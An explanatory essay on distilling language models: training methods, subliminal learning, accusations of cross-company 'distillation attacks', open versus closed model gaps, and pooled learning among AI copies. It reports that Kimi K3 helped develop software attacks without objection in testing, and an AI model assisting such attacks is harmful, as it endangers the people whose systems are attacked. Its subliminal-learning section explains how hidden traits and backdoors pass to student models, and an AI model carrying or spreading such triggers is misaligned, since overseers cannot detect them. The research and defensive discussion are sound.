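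Another of its experiments makes a more direct comparison. The researchers improved a model by reinforcement learning, then used the improved model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. In a further test, the student nearly matched its teacher after 5,120 graded attempts at a single mathematics problem.

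One problem can't teach much mathematics, so the student must have learned a way of working that drew on knowledge it already had. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and that teaching the strategy takes little computation once someone has found it. But the lab considers the broad knowledge from a model's original training very difficult to distil.

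### Keeping old skills

On-policy distillation can also help a model retain abilities that further training would otherwise erode. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, which damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. The lab then used the original model as the teacher to restore that ability.

| Stage | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
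| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

The model retained 53% of its instruction-following ability after training on documents alone and 98% at the end. It also kept most of the new knowledge. The method requires prompts that exercise the skill and an old version of the model that still has it, so it protects only the abilities that somebody thinks to include.

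The same approach can change a model's habits without much effect on its ability. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that a student learned its teacher's shorter style of reasoning and performed as well as before, although the training did not reward correct answers.

### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained many teacher-student pairs of language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights. As the teacher improved, the student improved at first and then got worse. A very good teacher makes distinctions that a weak student can't reproduce, and the mismatch between their probabilities grows. The researchers call this the capacity gap. It depends on how well each model can learn, which reflects both its size and how much training it gets.

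*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports two further ways a strong teacher can fail. First, the teacher and student may work through problems too differently. The researchers trained the same student separately with two teachers of equal size and broadly similar scores. The teacher whose most likely next words overlapped more with the student's gave better results. The overlap with the other teacher caught up later in training, but the scores of the student it trained did not.

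Second, the teacher may have no skills that the student lacks. A model with 1.5 billion weights had learned from R1's samples and then improved through reinforcement learning. The researchers distilled a model with seven billion weights into it. This teacher had learned from the same samples and scored slightly higher. The student's performance fell to about its level before reinforcement learning, and it fell just as far when the teacher was an earlier version of the student. The larger teacher scored higher because it fit the same data better, and distillation replaced the student's improved behavior with the older behavior.

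Teachers that had gone through extra reinforcement learning produced much larger gains. Li and colleagues also got some failing pairs to work by first training the student on the teacher's text, which made the two work in more similar ways. They found that the teacher's grades became less reliable as the student's answers grew longer, so the method may work less well for long tasks.

These results show that benchmark scores are a poor guide to what one model can learn from another. They also support the suggestion, made in the 2023 discussion of the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate, that models trained on much the same text can learn little from each other.

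### Whether students can surpass their teachers

A student can outperform its teacher even without seeing any correct answers. Busbridge and colleagues found cases of this when the student was the stronger learner. But their scaling law assumes that a student with unlimited size and data would exactly match its teacher. Under that assumption, a student trained solely on one teacher's probabilities can do better only while its imitation is imperfect, presumably because it fails to copy some of the teacher's quirks and errors.

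A student can improve more when it learns from several teachers. In their speech experiments, Hinton and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design and distilled their averaged probabilities into one network. It scored 60.8%, compared with 58.9% for a single network trained in the usual way and 61.1% for all ten together, and only one network had to run instead of ten. Simply averaging the ten networks' weights would not have worked, because they started from different random weights.

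Distillation can save a developer the cost of reaching a certain level of performance, and the student can still improve with further training. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on its distilled models but expected that doing so would improve them substantially. In Li and colleagues' experiments, two of the models, one used as a student and one as a teacher, had been distilled from R1 and then improved through reinforcement learning.

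### When distillation saves computing

Running the teacher can take more computing than training the student, as in the hospital example. As a rule of thumb, each unit of text takes six operations per weight to train a model and two to run it. A teacher ten times the size of its student therefore adds 20 operations for every weight in the student, raising the total from 6 to 26. Distillation then saves computing only if the student needs less than 23% as much text as it would without the teacher. If ten such students share the teacher's stored probabilities, the limit rises to 75%.

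Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training over a wide range of budgets. Distillation was more efficient only when the student's budget was below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or had other uses. A developer who wants one model and has no teacher would do better to train it directly. With enough data and compute, ordinary training always matched distillation.

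These results are for learning to predict ordinary web text, where every unit of text is already a training example. They are much less favourable than the savings of 90% or more in the reasoning experiments. Savings were larger there because relearning a skill through reinforcement learning means finding a good way of solving problems by trial and error, which takes a lot of computation for each thing learned. Distillation therefore saves most on skills that take a lot of computation to discover but are easy to demonstrate, and least on broad knowledge that the student could learn directly from text.

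### Different tokenizers

Training on text works with any pair of tokenizers, because the student splits the teacher's text into its own tokens. That is how R1's outputs could be used to train both Qwen and Llama models. Training on probabilities is harder when the tokenizers differ. If the teacher splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", but the student splits it into "str", "aw" and "berry", the teacher's probability for "straw" has no counterpart in the student.

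*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) compares the probabilities that two models with different tokenizers give to the same stretch of text. Suppose the teacher splits "strawberry" into "straw", with a probability of 0.5, and then "berry", with a probability of 0.8. Multiplying these gives 0.40 for the whole word. The student splits the word into three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.27. Training moves the student's 0.27 towards 0.40. The student learns only from the teacher's probability for the whole word, not from its probabilities for the alternatives.

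Another method sorts both models' probabilities from highest to lowest and matches them by rank. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) points out that this discards the information about which unit each probability belongs to. Student B in the cat example would get a perfect score, because it has the same three numbers as the teacher in a different order.

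Matching only the units that both vocabularies contain avoids that error but ignores the rest. Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) found in *X-Token* that this can suppress units essential to a task. Their method, which uses a table of approximate correspondences between the two vocabularies, had the best average accuracy among those they tested in all four pairings of teacher and student. Adding a second teacher with different strengths raised accuracy by another 1.30 points. Researchers are still proposing new methods, such as *CSD* (2026), but mismatched tokenizers now seem more likely to add work and lose detail than to prevent this kind of training.

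### Converting a model to another design

Developers can also train a modified copy of a model, such as one with a new tokenizer, to match the original's predictions.

Changing the architecture takes more work. In its attention layers, a transformer compares each unit of text with all the earlier ones, so long documents take a lot of computation to process. Some other designs keep a fixed-size running summary of the earlier text instead. To convert a transformer to such a design, developers can copy the weights that fit, such as those in the MLP blocks, and replace the attention layers. They then train the new layers to imitate the old ones, and the whole model to reproduce the original transformer's outputs.

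For two models of equal size, each unit of text takes eight operations per weight, six for the student and two for the teacher. A conversion that uses 1% as much text as the original training therefore needs about 1.3% as much computing, and some conversions have used less than that. So little computing is enough because the copied weights already hold most of the knowledge, and distillation only has to fit the new layers to them. Retention still needs careful testing, because a fixed-size summary can't preserve every detail of a long document.

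### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Distillation also passes on unintended traits. The ChatGPT imitations picked up its caution along with its tone and produced less toxic text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that an unwanted trait can transfer even when developers remove every example that displays it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982", and the researchers remove anything that refers to cats. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these samples and ask it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is. In some cases, the student names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning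 data contained only numbers.

A simplified example shows why it matters that the teacher and student come from the same model. Suppose one weight in a model slightly affects both how often it writes the digit 7 and how much it favours cats. A teacher that favours cats will then write a few more 7s. A student copied from the same model learns to write more 7s by raising that weight, which also makes it favour cats. In an unrelated model, the weight that affects 7s might not affect how much it favours cats.

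Real models spread such links over many weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence from Schrodi and colleagues that the effect depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving those positions out of training mostly prevented the transfer.

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, which is also what makes averaging weights work. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that Draganov and colleagues found transfer between different models when the prompts covered many subjects. Ordinary distillation also uses broad prompts, so choosing a teacher from another model family may not reliably prevent the effect.

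The effect may not be general. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so those results don't show whether the effect occurs without LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* adds that when a student names owls, it may have picked up a liking for owls, or the concept of owls may just be more active in it.

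A fondness for cats is harmless, but other experiments have transferred backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Developers who test a student only for its teacher's known faults may also miss related faults. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student whose teacher had been given a favourite colour could move further towards a related colour than towards the teacher's own.

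Companies that distil from their own models are especially exposed, because their teachers and students often derive from the same model. Reading the training data won't reveal the problem if the data is only numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* instead looks for the trait in the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's weights. This works without the training data but requires access to the model that the student started from.

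## Copying between rival companies and the gap between leader and follower

A student model can learn from its teacher's answers alone, and the leading AI companies sell their models' answers to the public. Anyone who collects enough of them can train a competing model, even against the seller's wishes. In 2011 Hanson expected AI secrets to leak as employees changed jobs, but by 2026 American AI companies were complaining of a leak through their own products.

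### What the accusers have published

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of training on answers from Claude, its family of language models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) by SCSP, a Washington policy group.

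| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main purposes, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for use in reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using software tools, coding, analysing data |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

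Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses and from data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It says other companies had seen the same activity in some cases. It also reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. But Anthropic's post doesn't include the underlying records, and SCSP cautions that the counts are allegations that haven't been independently verified.

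Even accurate counts of requests would show only who asked for what, not what a laboratory did with the answers or how much its next model gained from them. Anthropic's further claim that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on copying is therefore an inference.

In February 2026, the month of Anthropic's first accusations, OpenAI sent its complaint in a letter to the House select committee on competition with China. Toner (2026), a policy researcher at Georgetown University, cited the letter in Senate testimony in April, along with similar warnings from Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's dispute with DeepSeek was already a year old when it sent the letter. When R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, as Nathan Lambert recalls in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter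 Interconnects.

The US government went further in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused those four companies and two more, StepFun and Z.ai, of taking billions of units of text from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called copying the core of these companies' strategy, citing the campaigns' scale and sophistication. That evidence is weak because large models train on trillions of units, so billions could be a minor addition or, if they teach the right skill, an important one.

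Some of the details also don't fit together. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September, according to the model table of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later versions of R1 and V3. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

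They also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect as a teacher. Dated records of the requests and of Moonshot's training data could settle this, but neither side has provided any.

Chinese developers themselves provide the clearest public evidence that they train on the outputs of American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and fine-tuned an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. In another paper, Alibaba's own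 researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. These papers establish that the practice is ordinary in China, but not how much it has contributed to the companies' best models.

### China's answer, and copying in the other direction

China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' accusation baseless the day after it appeared. It described distillation as a neutral method that AI companies everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and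 Z.ai, which know what their models were trained on, did not immediately answer AP's request for comment.

Chinese officials had been less dismissive in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

The Commerce Ministry also claimed that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and at least one case supports it. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines Lab originally trained its model Inkling independently, but began fine-tuning it with text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that other prominent American developers build products directly on Chinese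 open models. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, told a federal court that distillation is something "generally all the AI companies do".

These cases differ in whether the owner agreed. Moonshot releases its weights for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. SCSP calls authorisation the key distinction, and it matters a great deal in deciding who is at fault. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people also accuse the accusers of training on other people's data without permission. But learned knowledge moves between projects in the same way with or without consent. If Kimi K2.5 did learn from Claude, some of what Claude had learned may have reached Inkling too, by a route that was lawful for the American company.

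### Defences and penalties

Anthropic has built automated systems that look for copying in its traffic. It shares technical indicators with other companies and checks certain kinds of account more strictly. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for customers. The US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to anyone they suspect of copying, but an honest customer suspected by mistake would also get the altered answers. Toner described to the Senate a similar trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to get.

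Hiding a model's written reasoning is a more precise defence, because student models learn so much from that reasoning. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's reasoning to users because it feared copying. Thorbecke (2026) recounts in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* that Anthropic tried another defence, putting hidden code in its programming tool, Claude Code, to track users' locations, but removed it after critics objected to the invasion of privacy.

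Distillation isn't illegal, so the American government has mostly relied on threats. By May 2026 the issue was driving bills in Congress, an executive order and committee oversight, according to *The Distillation Panic* (bayesiansapien, 2026), a summary of an essay by Lambert. In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, an export blacklist, would be "on the table" for companies whose copying crossed into theft. In mid-November Reuters was still describing warnings and talks, and reported that Chinese developers had asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

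The security argument for such measures is that copying a model's abilities doesn't necessarily copy its safeguards. Anthropic considers copied models unlikely to keep its protections, and Just Security cites research suggesting that copying can weaken them. The models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 did pick up some of its caution. But companies also protect their models with separate filters, which training on a model's answers doesn't reproduce. When the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, it helped develop attacks on software without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

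### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this roughly compares China with the United States. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months and 8 points behind on average. In October 2025, the same index showed a three-month lag. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap* gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for the 8-point estimate.

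*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates an open model's lag in months by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By June the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4-month lag does not measure how long GLM-5.2's makers will need to reach 60.

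Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private tests, which developers can't prepare for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, the outside companies that host open models for such tests may run them badly, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

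Estimates of the gap are somewhat larger for cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on its own cyber index. The two groups used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap grew after July.

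### What it costs to catch up

A lag of a few months is surprising given how little computing the followers have. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Reaching a level that somebody else has already reached evidently takes much less computing than getting there first. Epoch's model table allows a rough estimate of how much less:

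| Closed model | Open-weight model with a similar score | Time between releases | Training computing, closed ÷ open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142.2) | 3 months | 8 |
| Grok 4 (147.4) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 6½ months | 86 |

The second ratio is much less reliable. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative and thinks the model was probably inefficient for its size. Both ratios leave out experiments, failed runs, and any computing American companies used to produce answers that the followers copied.

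A large saving in computing does not prove that a company copied a rival. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 140.8 in August 2025, slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with about a seventh of the computing. OpenAI had better models of its own to learn from, and newer methods than Anthropic had used six months earlier.

### Four reasons for a small gap

A follower that uses published methods can skip the experiments that led to them. Epoch gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. OpenAI had published little about how o1 worked, but knowing that it could be done was enough to make others try. Epoch doubts that borrowed methods can make up for a tenfold difference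 in computing power, partly because the leaders read the followers' papers too.

Open weights help most companies, and they explain why the other followers stay close to the best follower. They can't explain how the best open-weight model got so close to the leaders, because its developer had no better open-weight model to download.

The effect of copied outputs is harder to judge. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion units of text from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. He thinks that is enough to noticeably improve a model's later training, compared with the 20 billion units of fine-tuning data used for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. By the same assumption, DeepSeek collected about 1.5 to 4 billion units. Lambert calls this negligible, and it is little for a flagship model, but it could teach a particular skill. Epoch estimates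 that distilling R1 into smaller models takes around 4 billion units.

Epoch concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that copying outputs can probably cut the computing a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. The savings vary a lot by test. In graduate-level science, Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 matched other models that had used several times more computing, and in mathematics they matched models that had used roughly hundreds of times more. As a broader measure, Epoch cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Its developers also used methods other than distillation, so Epoch treats the factor of six as an upper limit on distillation's savings.

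Beren, a researcher at the American company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that answers copied from a rival's model mostly give a new model a starting point for reinforcement learning, and that the large gains come afterwards, when the model learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, which showed that this starting point is optional, though that version was less efficient to train and behaved somewhat oddly. In Beren's view, the harder problems are building varied practice tasks and checking answers reliably, which a laboratory has to solve itself.

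He adds that American companies pay human experts large sums to write out solutions, and that Chinese companies could do the same at home but copy because it is much cheaper. If he is right, re-learning this knowledge costs as much as hiring those experts, and blocking access to American models would raise Chinese companies' costs without stopping their work.

### What would tell the reasons apart

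A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale copying the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying copying was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The history of the gap doesn't fit the official's view very well. On SCSP's chart of Epoch's index, the Chinese lag fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, and much of that drop came before the campaigns the agencies describe. The lag then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the alleged copying continued. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the leaders may have sped up in 2025, so the chart can't rule out copying. SCSP warns that benchmarks can't distinguish gains due to Chinese engineering from gains due to distillation.

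A student model should do best at what its teacher demonstrates and worst at what its teacher refuses to do, so a model's strengths and weaknesses are another clue to whether it was distilled. Kimi K3 scored 158 on Epoch's index, 5 points behind Claude Fable 5, but it was far behind American models on the hardest stages of attacking a web browser. The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain this, but Moonshot may simply have trained the model less on such attacks. The open models that AISI tested were also only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, not much more than the general lag.

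Some models leave more direct traces by claiming to be Claude. Lambert attributes this to training on text from Claude, but the claim shows only that the training data included such text, not how much it improved the model.

The best experiment would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results. Only the followers could run it, and they have little reason to publish the outcome. If American companies managed to cut off access, that would provide a natural experiment. The Chinese companies' lag should then grow quickly and stay large if copying is the core of their strategy. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* instead predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories and milder for big technology companies with their own data. Tighter US limits on chip exports at the same time would also widen the gap, making the two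 effects hard to separate. On 16 November, the US government announced that it would further restrict China's access to chips.

Evidence so far suggests that copying a better model's answers saves followers a good deal of work on skills that are new to them. But nobody has shown that copying is the main reason for the small gap between leader and follower.

### Catching up without overtaking

Bessent told an audience in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". There is a sensible argument behind this. A follower can copy a skill only after the leader has it, and then has to collect answers, train and release its own model. Epoch gives three months as an example of the training time alone. Meanwhile the leader keeps improving. If copying is otherwise perfect,

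gap = v × d − b

where v is how fast the leader improves, d is the delay before the follower's copy comes out, and b is what the follower adds through its own work. Suppose the leader gains 1 point a month and the delay is five months. A follower that only copies stays 5 points behind for ever. If it adds 2 points of its own, it is 3 behind. To overtake, it has to add more than 5. The leader can increase the delay by keeping its best models to itself for longer, although it then gives up the income from selling them.

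Models copied without permission also "do not replicate the full performance of the original", even if they look comparable on some benchmarks, according to an American government memo of April 2026 quoted by Daily AI Bites (2026). The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on this method could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. In the formula, that would make b smaller.

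But "never" is too strong, because b doesn't have to be small. A follower that starts from the leader's recent level can spend the money it saved on going further. As Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, copying helps a company develop its next models as well as its current one. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. Models distilled from R1 can likewise improve through reinforcement learning after copying.

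The company that trained Sonnet also owned the teacher model and had plenty of computing power, an advantage that Chinese followers lack. If a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power, and copying is worth as much to it as quadrupling that power, it is still at a 2.5-fold disadvantage. The leader can also read the rival's papers and download its weights, so it soon benefits from many of the rival's discoveries. The follower is most likely to overtake the leader if it obtains comparable computing power, or if it finds a large improvement and keeps it secret. Several of the leading Chinese laboratories publish their methods and weights, so they have given up much of their chance of overtaking through a secret improvement.

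## What pooled learning would do to the pace of AI progress

If AI systems could pool what they learn, the whole field might speed up and, as a separate effect, the leading company might pull further ahead. In the earlier example, a follower that only copied the leader stayed five months and 5 points behind. If pooling doubles the leader's speed and the delay stays at five months, the follower also improves twice as fast, but its model is now 10 points behind the leader's.

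### Sharing among copies and sharing among companies

A company can let the copies of its own model learn from one another and still keep the results from its rivals. What pooling does to the field depends on how common each kind of sharing becomes:

| | Companies share little | Companies share a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a model don't pool what they learn | Slow progress, with much repeated work | Faster progress, with companies close together |
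| Copies of a model pool what they learn | Fast progress for the company with the most copies at work | Fast progress for nearly everyone |

Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a single project pulls far ahead of the rest, requires copies of a model to share what they learn and companies not to. Hanson's scenario of collective growth requires companies to share, and growth is fastest if copies share too. Sharing between copies is technically much easier than sharing between companies. Copies of one model have the same ancestor, tokenizer and owner, so the owner can average their weights, while two rivals' models usually have none of these in common.

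*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a post in which Hanson listed what decides how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. He thought leads grow when competitors have unequal resources and when earlier wins make later ones easier, and shrink when information leaks, when competitors use the same standards, and when they own large shares in each other. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added several items, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Pooling among copies would speed up that cycle, and pooling among companies would act like a very large leak. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which of these forces would be stronger.

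### The argument from many copies

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) made an early case for faster progress. A person usually needs two or three decades of growing up and education before doing productive work, whereas a digital mind can be copied as fast as the hardware allows. Copies should also misunderstand each other less than people do, because their concepts would be very similar. A copy that had mastered a skill could give it to the others as a self-contained module. Sotala and Valpola (2012) considered minds that merge, noting that earlier writers had mostly expected copied minds to stay separate, with no special way of sharing what they learned after the copying.

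The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known recent version of the argument. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he imagines a Google run by copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central copy keeps sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they have learned, through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. Patel is only "25% sure" that this roughly describes how such firms would work. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes his later forecast that AI could improve explosively even without better algorithms, just by combining the experience of all the copies at work in the economy.

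The argument has four premises:

1. Copies that do different jobs gather different experience.
2. Their developer can combine what they have learned.
3. The combined knowledge improves all the copies.
4. Better copies get more and harder work, so they learn faster still.

Today's models hardly meet the first premise, because their weights normally stay fixed after release. What a copy learns on a job survives only if somebody writes it down. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, compares this to a line of saxophone students who each get one try and leave notes for the next. He argues that no set of notes will let a beginner play well at the first attempt, however many students add to it. Notes did help the banking agents, but a bank's rules are much easier to put into words than how to play the saxophone.

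A model with continual learning would keep updating its weights as it works. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw some evidence that continual learning can be solved, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved in 2026. In August 2026, Patel still described it as a future development.

Even with continual learning, the number of copies may matter less than the variety of their work. The thousandth copy that fills in tax returns will see mostly what the first 999 saw. In the DiLoCo experiments, going from eight copies to 64 improved the shared network only slightly. But a huge number of copies would be worth having for jobs with rare cases that matter a lot, such as a type of fraud that one copy in a million comes across.

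The second premise holds best when copies average their weights regularly. It's more doubtful for copies that learn separately for months with different customers, because networks whose weights have moved far from their shared starting point merge badly. Patel concedes that pooling many separately updated versions may be harder than updating one, but expects developers to solve this eventually. He also gives a reason to expect large companies to have their own versions. By his rough estimate, a model like DeepSeek's V3 runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 answers at once. A large company could send its own version that many requests at once, while a single user with a personal version might waste over 99% of the computing power.

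A simpler option is to train one central model on records of the copies' work. This avoids any trouble with merging but takes more computing than averaging. It also loses the clean transfer of skill modules that Sotala described, though he made that conditional on minds being easy to understand and modify, and neural networks so far are neither.

The third premise requires that what one copy learns be useful to other copies, and not all of it would be. Knowing where one law firm keeps its contracts would not help a copy working at a hospital. Skills that many employers need, such as noticing that a client has misunderstood a question, would be far more useful to share. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much on-the-job learning is of each kind.

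Douglas Engelbart's experience is a reason for caution about the fourth premise. In 1962 Engelbart, a computer scientist, proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson considers this about the best chance any small group has had to improve itself ahead of everyone else, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson thinks this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Unlike Engelbart, a company with millions of working AI copies might be able to supply such a community by itself.

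*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that AI could transform the economy even if models never learned on the job, because people would build around what the models can already do. This argument is about AI's economic impact and doesn't address whether pooled learning would make AI improve faster.

### Two simple limits

Some arithmetic shows the most that pooling could achieve. The numbers in this part are illustrative unless a source is named.

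Suppose N projects each know an amount K. A fraction o of this is common to all of them, and each project alone knows the rest of what it knows. Pooling counts the common part once and adds up the private parts:

pooled knowledge = K(o + N(1 − o))

| Who pools | Fraction in common | Pooled knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 projects | 0.9 | 1.4K |
| 5 projects | 0.5 | 3K |
| 1,000 copies of one model | 0.999 | 2K |

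If only 0.1% of what each of a thousand copies knows is unique to that copy, together they would know about twice as much as any one of them, though this might not double their ability. The formula gives an upper limit, because real transfers lose some knowledge and because two projects may share knowledge that the other three lack.

Pooling once gives a single jump in knowledge. To raise the pace permanently, the projects have to keep learning different things, and pooling makes this less likely because, once all five know the same 1.4K, they may well turn to the same next problem. They would do better to divide the work, but independent companies rarely arrange this.

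The other limit concerns time. If a project spends a fraction f of its development time on learning what another system already knows, then removing all of that work speeds development by at most

1/(1 − f)

A ten-month project that spends four months on relearning would still take six months without it, a speedup of about 1.7 times. At f = 0.9, the limit is ten times. Sotala describes the original form of this rule, Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a computer program when many processors share part of its work. He also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems. AI companies might likewise use the time they save to train a more ambitious model instead of releasing the same one sooner.

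*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research computing for the final training of its models and about 90% for experiments. If development time splits roughly the same way, and companies relearn things only in the final training, then f is about 0.1 and perfect transfer of weights would speed development by just 11%. But many experiments probably repeat what a rival has already tried. If sharing could also remove half of the experiments, f would be 0.55 and development could go 2.2 times as fast. On these assumptions, companies would gain much more from sharing their experimental results, including the failures, than from sharing their trained networks.

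### Whether there is enough to trade

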